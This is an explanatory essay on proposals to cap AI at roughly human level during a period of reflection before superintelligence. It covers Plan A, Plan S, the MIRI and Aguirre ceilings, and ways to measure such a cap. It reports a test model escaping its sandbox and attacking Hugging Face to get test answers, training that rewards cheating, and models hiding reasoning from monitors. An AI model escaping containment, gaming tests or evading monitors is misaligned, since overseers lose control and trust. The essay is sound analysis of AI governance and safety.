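# Capping AI at human level during a period of reflection before superintelligence

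## What is the proposal, and what does it sit between?

Some of the largest companies in the world are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Some writers think humanity should first take time to work out what it wants from the long-term future, because building superintelligence could settle that question before most people had considered it. One version of their plan caps AI at about human level during this period. People could build general AI systems about as able as a capable person and ask them for advice, but they could not build anything stronger until humanity had decided whether it wanted to.

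The plan borrows its central idea from moral philosophy, where it goes by the name of the long reflection.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea while at Oxford. MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, and Ord included it in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord's strategy, quoted from the book in *What is existential security*, has three phases in which humanity first makes itself safe, then deliberates, then acts on what it has learned.

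Ord calls the safe condition existential security. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Security means that this risk is low and stays low. The risk has to stay low because it accumulates over time. At a steady 1 percent per century, humanity would survive only another hundred centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth smaller than the last (1 percent, then 0.9, then 0.81), humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. So the first phase has to include lasting institutions as well as emergency work.

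The deliberation begins only after that. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of what people would discuss. How should they govern a growing number of settled planets? Should they alter their own bodies, and if so, should all humans keep certain traits in common? Do they want one unified future or many different ones, and would many need a constitution to prevent war between them? He pictured a public conversation that anyone could join, while others got on with their own projects.

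In the passages of *The Precipice* quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord hopes that reflection will produce a final answer about the best kind of future, or failing that, the answer people would converge on if they reasoned ideally. If reason cannot settle every dispute, he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. *Reading List Preview* also raises the question of who "we" are, since a reflective minority could do the deliberating and then come to regard everyone who disagreed as unreflective.

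MacAskill's argument for going slowly starts from past moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified. People today probably hold some views that will look as bad to their descendants, and a civilization that spread to the stars now would carry those mistakes with it. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, and compared this to a person thinking before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is a small share of a billion-year future, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

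Ord guesses that the period of reflection would last centuries or more, and MacAskill has also mentioned a million years. These figures don't come from calculations, and are mainly a way of saying that the stakes are large and there is little need to hurry. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime, because people would put off only the choices they couldn't reverse.

AI was part of this idea from early on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill suggested that AI systems could do moral philosophy and put arguments to people, who would keep the judgment of right and wrong for themselves, or hand it over only gradually. He called the alternative of telling obedient and very clever machines to work out what is right and then do it "quite a reckless thing to do", although he is sympathetic to the view that there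 are moral truths to find. He also thought it very unlikely that events would unfold in such an orderly way. His more recent essay, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), treats the long reflection as one of several candidates for a good halfway state, from which society could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

### Three orders of events

Ord's sequence leaves open whether to build superintelligence before the long reflection, and the capped plan is one answer. Ord told Fitch that he expects unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from those of the people it is supposed to serve, to be among the risks of the next hundred years. The first phase therefore has to deal with superintelligence somehow. People could learn to build it safely before the long reflection begins. Or they could hold it off and deliberate about whether to build it during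 the reflection, in which case they also have to decide how capable AI may become in the meantime.

The most cautious order of events allows only narrow tools during the reflection. A narrow tool does a limited kind of task while people direct it. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better at that job than any biologist but can't help with unrelated subjects such as pensions. People would have many such programs but would do the general thinking themselves.

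Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes much of the case for this. It argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist because it already has physicists, who would do better work with better instruments. If some great benefit does require stronger AI, humanity can wait until someone can build that AI safely, and nearly everyone will still enjoy the benefit. A catastrophe caused by rushing can't be undone. Some people would miss out by waiting, which is a real drawback, and the essay admits that cures for diseases would come later. However, its category of "Tool AI" includes general systems at human but not superhuman level as well as narrow tools, so part of the essay supports the capped plan.

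At the other extreme, people build superintelligence first and let it run or guide the reflection. It might find the answer and carry it out itself, or supply arguments and evidence while people still choose. Either way, the plan depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a common view that if alignment fails, humanity loses control for good, and if it succeeds, the aligned machine solves the remaining problems. The approach is appealing because an AI that outdid every philosopher and economist might get through centuries of human argument in a year, and could help to keep the world safe at the same time.

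MacAskill and Moorhouse think this leaves too much for later. Some hard decisions will come up before aligned superintelligence exists to help with them. Some opportunities will also close early. For example, people are more likely to agree to share power before it becomes clear who will end up with the most.

Technology may speed up tenfold, but people will not think or negotiate ten times faster. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the century from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. This is evidence about haste more than about superintelligence itself, and MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that superintelligent advisors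 might help people decide well. Still, it counts against any plan to build superintelligence first and work out how to handle it as events unfold.

The capped plan falls between these two. People agree on a ceiling, build general AI up to about human level, deliberate with its help, and only then decide whether to build superintelligence. "No" and "not yet" have to be possible answers, or the deliberation is only a delay. In addition to narrow tools, the plan provides a general advisor, an AI system that can give advice on nearly any question at about the level of a capable person. The human equivalent is a policy adviser whom a minister can ask about both pensions and a fisheries treaty, and who might notice that one affects the other.

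Supporters see two advantages in general advisors at human level. The first is that they could help bring together work on the questions on Ord's list, which span physics, law, ethics and politics. Specialised programs would leave this, the hardest part, to people who are short of time and expertise. The second is that the advisors would be no cleverer than capable people, who could therefore reasonably hope to follow their reasoning, catch their errors and overrule them. That may not be true of a superintelligence.

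People who would allow only AI tools worry that the plan gives up the safety of tools, because general AI of human ability can already deceive people, concentrate power and help build its own successors. Those who would build superintelligence first worry that advisors no better than capable people may leave humanity about as confused as before, and less well defended.

The plan also changes Ord's order, which puts safety first and reflection second. Under a cap, people would reflect while superintelligence was within reach, so the cap itself would have to keep them safe, at least from AI. Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. The summary of his interview in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026) lists a ceiling on capability as one of several places where he might draw the line.

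### What "human level" leaves open

Human level means ability comparable to people's across most mental work, but people's abilities vary widely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), takes the median human as its standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the 90th percentile of skilled adults. An AI advisor at the first level would check a contract about as well as an ordinary person, while one at the second would do it better than nine in ten people with the relevant training. Almost anyone would prefer the second advisor, but it is also much closer to the superintelligence that the cap is meant to hold off. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

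Their bar for superintelligence is far higher. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must take a tenth of the time or less. Such a system would do in a year what a large pharmaceutical company does in a decade, and would do much the same in law, engineering and every other field. A cap could sit almost anywhere in the wide range between the median person and superintelligence.

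AI systems are also far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them. The achievements they list for today's systems already include converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

Even an advisor that matched a capable person at every task would raise a further problem, because an AI can exceed people in more than one way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three in *Superintelligence* (2014).

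The simplest is speed. An advisor that thought just as people do, but a hundred times faster, would get through a year of human thought in under four days.

Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence is a large, well-organised group of minds of ordinary ability that vastly outperforms any such group that exists today. Companies and scientific communities already achieve things that none of their members could alone.

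The remaining form of superintelligence is quality, which is what most people mean by the word. A mind of this kind thinks better than ours, but it need not be faster or made up of many minds. No number of chimpanzees, given any amount of time, would work out the rules of algebra, and a mind of higher quality might similarly solve problems that no number of humans could. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could in time produce the other two, since a fast enough mind or a large enough group could do the research needed to design a better mind.

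A limit on how well a single advisor thinks caps quality but not speed or numbers, which depend mostly on how much computing power people provide. Genewein and colleagues count both among the advantages of digital minds, since more computing power can make an AI system think faster, and people can copy the system exactly, memories included. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient methods, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, then for every AI system that can run today, more copies could run than there are people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues call the tenfold figure conservative but also stress how uncertain it is. Growth in spending may well slow, but even without it, they expect the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work to fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars now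 would cost around a thousand dollars in ten years. A million fast advisors, each no cleverer than a good civil servant, might comply with a cap on quality and still together amount to the superintelligence it was meant to prevent.

Anyone who wants to defend the capped plan therefore has several questions to answer:

- What exactly does the cap limit, whose ability does it use as the standard, and can anyone measure it when abilities are so uneven?
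- Would it hold as chips and methods improved, with rival states and companies tempted to cheat and AI systems able to do AI research themselves?
- What would general advisors contribute that human experts with good narrow tools could not?
- How would people tell good advice from bad on subjects they do not understand?
- Would an advisor at human level really be less able to manipulate people, given that it might talk to millions of them at once?
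- Who would control the advisors, and could the cap keep that group from gathering power over everyone else?
- How long should the period last, and who would have the right to end it?

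## Who has proposed such a cap, and in what form?

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published the most detailed proposal for a cap in July 2026. The proposal, *AI 2040*, is a scenario by six authors that covers the years 2027 to 2040. In it, the United States and China agree to hold AI at the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* instead recommends the course it describes, which it calls Plan A.

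According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, they wrote their policy proposal as fiction because they think most proposals for AI policy fall apart once someone tries to write down in detail how they would succeed, and they wanted to put their own through that test. They let the American government choose wisely and asked how everyone else would respond, including rivals who try to get the better of the deal. Readers can't easily tell advice from prediction in the result, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director and a former OpenAI researcher, regrets not having made this clearer. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he says that, as a rule of thumb, a few key policies are recommendations and the rest is what the authors expect to happen if governments adopt them.

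### The deal and its ceiling

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028. The next year the president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because its leaders have similar worries about social disruption and uncontrollable machines. They are also losing the race, he says, so an enforced tie would benefit them.

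Both countries halt new training runs for about six months while inspectors establish where the chips are and engineers install monitoring devices. Existing AI systems go on serving customers. Most other countries join, and in 2030 research restarts under four principles:

- Governments slow progress down whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies publish nearly everything about how they train AI, though customers keep their privacy.
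- Firms in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best systems.
- If the deal collapses, the rivals destroy the data centres they have built since signing it, so that a new race would not start from a much larger stock of chips.

There is no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, watches the others, and bargains or threatens when it sees something it doesn't like.

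The United States and China raise the ceiling together through the early 2030s and stop in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses the top human experts in every field. Kokotajlo describes this level as AI that is as good as a top expert in basically every profession but not substantially better.

That sets "human level" high, and the ceiling limits only the AIs' quality, not their speed or number. The AIs in the scenario run at perhaps a hundred times human speed, and their number could double once or twice a year. Governments eventually ration chips and robots to about one doubling a year, but they do so because they fear the effects of such rapid economic growth.

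### Why the authors stop at expert level

The proposal sets the cap at a level where its authors think people could still control the AIs. Control here means measures that stop an AI from doing harm even if it wants to. In the scenario, AIs work in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. Testers also train AIs to misbehave without getting caught, and engineers close the gaps those AIs find.

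Kokotajlo thinks this could work for tasks at human level, because a human expert can check whether the AI's work is right, while nobody could check a superintelligence's. Expert-level AI could still transform the economy, so he thinks people could have many of the benefits without much of the risk.

The choice of human level rests on a guess about where control would stop working. When a commenter challenged the plan online, the AI Futures Project accepted that if control fails for expert-level AI, governments would have to pause at some lower level where it works. The commenter thought AI had already passed that level before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

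An incident that Kokotajlo discussed with 80,000 Hours gives this worry some support. OpenAI was testing a model's hacking skills in an environment its developers believed was sealed when the model broke out, reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test answers. Plan A calls for much stronger defences, so the escape doesn't prove they would fail, but the model was also well below the proposed ceiling.

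### What the AIs do in the 2030s

The AIs spend most of their time on economic work and safety research. Once an AI can do an expert's job, the workforce can grow as fast as factories make chips and robots, and in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year. Few Americans still have jobs (8 percent in 2036–37 according to 80,000 Hours, or 17 percent in 2038 according to Hamamoto). Americans live on a citizens' dividend, which the government funds by selling permits for computing power and robots. By 2035 it is worth about $1 million per American adult, while people abroad receive an average of $9,000. The authors don't consider that difference fair and call it a political concession. All these sums come from their own economic model, and they say they are unsure of the figures.

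The safety research begins with AIs that nobody trusts. These AIs do what useful work they can under safeguards, while researchers change how they are trained and observe the effect on their behaviour. For example, companies now train AI on some exercises that it can pass only by cheating, which probably teaches it to cheat. With more time, the companies could find and remove those exercises.

Kokotajlo expects a few years of this to produce AIs that are honest as far as anyone can tell. Researchers could look inside them and find no secret plotting, but couldn't guarantee what they would do in untested situations. Vast numbers of these AIs would then search for a design that people could prove to be safe, perhaps one that isn't a neural network. He thinks humans working alone would probably need more than a decade, but a billion honest expert AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed might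 need only a few years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, doubts that the plan would get this far. According to Kokotajlo, people there expect officials to approve AIs that only seem honest, and later research would then depend on those AIs. Plan A also raises this concern, and describes the mistaken approval of a dangerous AI as the most likely way for the plan to fail.

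Deliberation gets much less attention. Astral Codex Ten describes something between research and debate about which values AIs should have, including whether they should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity, or look for moral truths on their own. Alexander doesn't expect the world to agree. Each country would probably give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the AIs would settle any conflicts by bargaining with each other in ways that people couldn't follow. Ord wanted humanity to think first about what kind of future to aim for, but this is mostly left until after 2040, when superintelligences solve the philosophical problems that can be solved and help human governments plan the rest.

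One commenter asked why the people in the story don't have their AIs work out moral philosophy before they negotiate a treaty on dividing up space. The AI Futures Project replied that this was basically the right thing to do, but that making AIs good enough at philosophy might be very hard. It hoped that many people would have access to human-level AIs for many years and would make progress on this. It also said that the authors should have thought about the problem more carefully.

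The scenario does include something like the capped plan's general advisors. Its AI forecasters and honest AI advisors are meant to help voters and politicians see where a policy would lead and notice if they are losing power. But the pause at the top of the human range lasts only about five years, while Ord guessed that reflection would take centuries. During those years, people's lives would change faster than ever, and as Kokotajlo points out, people would still think at ordinary human speed.

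The pause also ends differently. In the story, regulators loosen the limits because the safety research has succeeded. Kokotajlo would extend the pause if the research hadn't succeeded or if society were in too much turmoil, but the plan doesn't require humanity to decide that it wants superintelligence. People also take a step they couldn't take back before superintelligence arrives. In Alexander's account, they give AIs of roughly human level the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while presidents continue to run everyday policy. Hamamoto describes institutions handing over so much that humans could no longer shut the AIs down. A reflection period meant to precede irreversible choices would have to come before this handover.

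### The authors' odds

Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't expect governments to follow their advice. He told 80,000 Hours that they put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Hamamoto, who went back to the scenario's supplements in October 2026, reports a range of 3 to 15 percent. Kokotajlo's group considers a race at nearly full speed the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 percent.

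Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His co-author Eli Lifland is more pessimistic. The figures that Hamamoto reproduces from him imply a 28 percent chance that misaligned AIs take over despite the deal, and he gives only a 42 percent chance of a great future. The remaining 30 percent or so covers futures in which AIs don't take over but things still turn out less well than they could.

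Lifland also estimated the risk of takeover under the alternatives. He put it at about 50 percent if the United States sabotages Chinese AI to gain time (Plan B), 60 percent if the leading company spends part of its lead on safety (Plan C), and 75 percent in an outright race (Plan D). He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other three.

Ryan Greenblatt, another of the six authors, had published a similar ladder in 2025, with Plans A to E running from the most political will to the least. He put the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, a strong international agreement, at 13, 20 and 45 percent under Plans B, C and D, and at 75 percent under Plan E, where almost nobody with influence takes the danger seriously. So two co-authors of the same plan differ by a factor of four on how dangerous a deal of this kind would be. They agree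 that more time means less risk, and the numbers are best read as expressing that view.

The group has also tested the plan in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of these began with the United States and China already wanting a deal, and they went much better on average than the many that began with a race. Some still failed. In one, governments restricted computing power without being able to see what companies used it for, and tightened the limits so far that safety research barely advanced. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Because these exercises assumed that both countries wanted a deal, they are no guide to whether the two would reach one.

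The scenario's calendar already looks too slow. Its deal comes in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automatic. In their "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the group's forecasters wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. If that forecast is right, a president who followed the scenario's dates would open negotiations about two years after the event the deal was meant to precede. Kokotajlo had said in July that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same, partly because a breakthrough might come while the two countries were still talking.

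### Plan S: stopping where AI is now

The authors also describe a more cautious course, Plan S, for "shut it all down". Their version would let companies keep running their existing AI systems, and even build data centres to serve more customers, but nobody could create new systems. This would also cap AI at whatever level it had reached when the plan took effect. Kokotajlo thinks AI would still bring changes as large as the internet's over the following twenty years, because people have barely begun to find uses for existing models.

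He is quite sympathetic to Plan S. It would spare people the upheaval of the 2030s in Plan A, and it might be better at preventing a concentration of power. But he prefers Plan A, mainly because he doesn't trust a ban to last. If a new president ended it after several years, the race would resume and people would have learned little about making AI safe, whereas under Plan A that research would have advanced. He also worries about secret projects. Under Plan A, the open projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of a hidden one, but under a ban, even a slow hidden project might eventually reach superintelligence first. A ban would also give up the benefits of better AI.

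One commenter proposed making the ban harder to reverse by having governments destroy the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that supply those factories. Rebuilding them would take ten to twenty years, which would leave time to repair a broken agreement. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main doubt was that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would give little advantage under Plan A, might be decisive in a world with hardly any others.

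Other commenters cared more about what people would do with the time. One wanted to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide about superintelligence. Kokotajlo's side answered that raising the whole population's intelligence substantially would take at least forty years. Another commenter wanted to pause general AI as soon as possible, still allow a few narrow uses such as drug development, and let society absorb the AI of 2026 over the next 50 to 100 years. This commenter thought that most people don't want to live in the world Plan A would create, and that even a million dollars a year wouldn't make up for its new problems.

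That last objection would apply even if Plan A worked exactly as intended. The rest of the dispute is mostly about how long governments can keep an agreement. Kokotajlo says he would favour something much closer to Plan S if he were convinced that a deal could last for decades.

### Other places to draw the line

MacAskill has also backed a "Pause at human-level", partly because he thinks extra time at that point would be especially valuable. Because he hopes for a good halfway state, his position is closer to the long reflection than Plan A is.

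In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that a safety strategy can aim at an intermediate milestone instead of going straight for safe superintelligence. His examples include a global pause, AI that can do safety research by itself, and digital copies of human brains. Plan A combines the first two. Governments stop at a level where AI can do the research, then use that AI to find out whether they can safely go further.

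Companies have begun to use similar language. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on AI that are relative to human abilities and change over time. It specifies neither a number nor an enforcer, so a company could endorse the principle and still disagree with every proposal to apply it.

Two other proposals are more specific and draw the line lower. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), his essay arguing for "Tool AI", the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes barring systems that are highly general, highly capable and highly autonomous all at once. A general advisor that answered questions under human direction could be allowed, but not an equally capable system that pursued long projects by itself. Because officials can't measure autonomy directly, he would also limit computing power to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP),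 the basic steps of calculation, for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running one.

MIRI's draft of an international agreement has a ceiling a thousand times lower. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and monitor their use, and the agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. It would hold until people could develop superintelligence safely. Its drafters accept that the world would go without some useful AI and that the United States would give up its lead, because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous. Under the agreement, nobody would build the expert-level AIs that Plan A relies on for safety research, so humans would have to do most of that research.

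| Proposal | Ceiling | Length | Enforcer | Permitted uses | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Top human experts in every field, reached in 2035 | About ten years from the deal to superintelligence, longer if necessary | The United States and China, then most countries, each regulating its own companies | Nearly all economic work, safety research and advice | Regulators are confident that AI is aligned |
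| Plan S | Whatever AI exists when the ban begins | At least a few years, possibly indefinite | Governments, through an international agreement | Existing AI systems | Left open |
| Aguirre's closed gates | No AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous at once; 10²⁷ FLOP for training | No fixed term | Governments, through limits on computing power | Narrow tools, and general AI up to human level under human direction | People can build stronger AI safely |
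| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP for training | No fixed term | A coalition led by the United States and China | Existing AI systems and small new ones | People can develop superintelligence safely |

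## Can "roughly human level" be defined and measured?

Plan A describes its ceiling by comparison with people, which gives an inspector nothing to measure directly. Aguirre and MIRI set theirs in FLOP, which an inspector can count, but nobody can work out from a FLOP count how capable a model will be. Anyone who wants to cap AI at human level has to decide which people are the standard and then find a measurement that shows when an AI has reached it.

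### Which people?

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI by the share of skilled adults it can match. A "competent" system reaches the median, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately. It rated AlphaFold as already superhuman at predicting protein structures, but put the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest general level, roughly equal to an unskilled person. Because the scale has several levels instead of a single threshold, a treaty could in principle specify one of them as the cap.

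*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It draws on a theory of intelligence from psychology to divide mental ability into ten areas, including mathematics, reading and writing, working memory and speed, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60 percent. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

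A definition like this shows when AI has caught up with people, but it doesn't set the upper limit that a cap needs. Under Hendrycks's scheme, no area can add more than 10 percent to the score. A system with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90 percent and count as below human level, however far it surpassed people in those nine areas.

Plan A's standard, the top human expert in every field, has a different problem because no such person exists. An advisor who was the best tax lawyer, the best virologist and the best historian of China would be more like a large university whose departments all talked to each other. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, which is just beyond that point. Plan A's ceiling is therefore closer to superintelligence than the phrase "human level" suggests.

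The median adult is probably too low a standard for a reflection period, since an advisor at that level would know little about treaties or population ethics. The competent professional, around Morris's 90th percentile, seems a better standard. Governments already take advice from such people and have some experience checking it.

### The mathematics of late 2026

These standards are harder to apply because an AI can be much better at some things than others, as recent results in mathematics show. In November 2026, people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). This problem, open since the late 1970s, is an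 algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. The proofs show that no method using a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the paper constructs a transformation that doesn't.

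The best living mathematicians had not managed any of this. Yet Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks models still can't drive a research programme, though they help researchers turn ideas into working results. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) summarises the interview in which he said this.

Existing models would therefore already violate a rule that no AI ability may exceed that of the best humans. To enforce it, governments would have to withdraw those models or get companies to remove their mathematical ability while keeping their other abilities.

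A cap on a model's average ability would let strengths and weaknesses cancel out, so a model could be far better than people at mathematics if it were poor enough at something else. A cap on its weakest ability would permit even more, since a model could surpass everyone at mathematics, hacking and persuasion and still be legal because it forgot each conversation when it ended. A company could also leave that flaw in place on purpose to stay under the cap.

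Negotiators could instead cap only the abilities that would endanger the deliberation. Superhuman mathematics is among the easier abilities to accept, because a computer can check a proof line by line, and people don't have to trust the author of a proof that passes. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for the proof checker Lean. No program can check advice about how to divide up space or whether to build superintelligence. So a cap might let AI far exceed human ability where people can verify the results, and hold it near human level in persuasion, strategy, hacking and AI research.

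But all these abilities may have the same source. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various methods companies use mostly harness an intelligence produced by one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, a company can't easily make a model better at mathematics while limiting its ability at strategy.

### One advisor or a billion

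Even a perfect test of a single advisor would not measure how many advisors there are. Over Plan A's five-year pause, a million advisors would become 32 million if their number doubled once a year, or just over a billion if it doubled twice a year, yet a test of any one of them would give the same result at the end as at the beginning.

Speed has a similar effect. Suppose the test for superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' paper uses 50,000 experts, who put in 500,000 years of work over their ten years. An AI that runs at a hundred times human speed does a hundred years of work in a year, so 5,000 such AIs would do the same amount of work in the one year allowed.

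More hours of work don't always help, because some problems depend on experiments that can't be sped up, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. But Plan A's AIs would number far more than 5,000. Genewein and colleagues also list large groups of cooperating AIs as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside bigger models, new designs and AI that improves itself.

A cap meant to limit the total would therefore need a second rule, which could restrict inference compute across a whole country or the number of advisors that may work together on one job. Plan A's rationing of chips would do part of this.

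### Compute, test scores and task length

Training compute is useful as a yardstick because inspectors can estimate it before a model exists by counting chips and the hours they run. However, it is only loosely related to ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many had used far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Aguirre's limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, so some of the most capable models in the world used less than a tenth of what it would allow. A limit on training compute also does not restrict inference compute, and the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year as methods improve.

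Benchmarks measure ability more directly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index therefore picks up gains that come late in training, which matters for any cap.

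However, the index compares models with each other, and no point on it corresponds to an average person or an expert. A 10-point step also isn't necessarily the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale, just as going from an IQ of 100 to 115 isn't necessarily the same increase as going from 115 to 130. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that tests stop being useful once models can pass them. And a company learns its model's score only after training the model, when it may already have broken the limit.

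METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human professionals on a range of tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This measure uses a unit that is easy to understand. But an advisor that is wrong half the time on a week's work is very different from a colleague who usually gets it right. The tasks also need answers that someone can mark, which rules out most of what people would discuss during a reflection period. It is also unclear what length would count as human level, since some people spend forty years on one problem.

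The available measures don't match closely even for past progress. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, while progress on METR's measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The parties to a treaty would have responded quite differently depending on which measure it used.

### Research automation and monitoring

Some people would rather measure the specific danger that worries them. If the main danger is an intelligence explosion, a cap could limit how much AI research is automated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants companies to track this, along with a model's overall ability after training and its ability to evade monitoring, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

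Measuring research automation requires comparing how fast research is going with how fast it would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. The companies also hold the evidence. Research automation is an incomplete measure for setting a limit on AI advisors, because an AI could be poor at designing AI but extremely persuasive. A government could also forbid companies to use expert-level AI for AI research without reducing the AI's ability to do that research if the ban ended.

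A limit based on monitoring comes closer to Plan A's own reason for stopping at expert level. It would allow any ability as long as people could see what the model was doing. But a monitor who sees nothing wrong may be watching an honest model or one that has learned to hide misbehavior, and it gets harder to tell which as models improve.

Much current monitoring relies on reading what models write as they reason. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects evidence that models that predict text better can also do more work without writing down any reasoning. Better prediction may therefore make this monitoring less useful, which is one argument for limiting how well models predict text.

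### Log-perplexity

Pachocki proposed such a limit in November 2026. He wants AI companies to agree on common ceilings, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The tester shows the model the first three words, notes the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The average of these values over all tokens in the test text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss.

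To turn a score back into a probability, one raises the number *e* to the power of minus the score. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, and *e* to the power of −0.99 is 0.37. The model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76, which gives 0.47. So the average probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. (This is the geometric mean, the kind of average suited to numbers that multiply.)

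The rise of ten percentage points applies to every token, so its effect compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the difference of 0.23 per token adds up to 23, so the newer model gives the whole passage a probability *e*²³ (about ten billion) times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At those scores, a model would assign the correct token a probability of about one half.

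The table below adds several other models. Kaplan published capability scores for some of them, using Anthropic's own index. The figures for those models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
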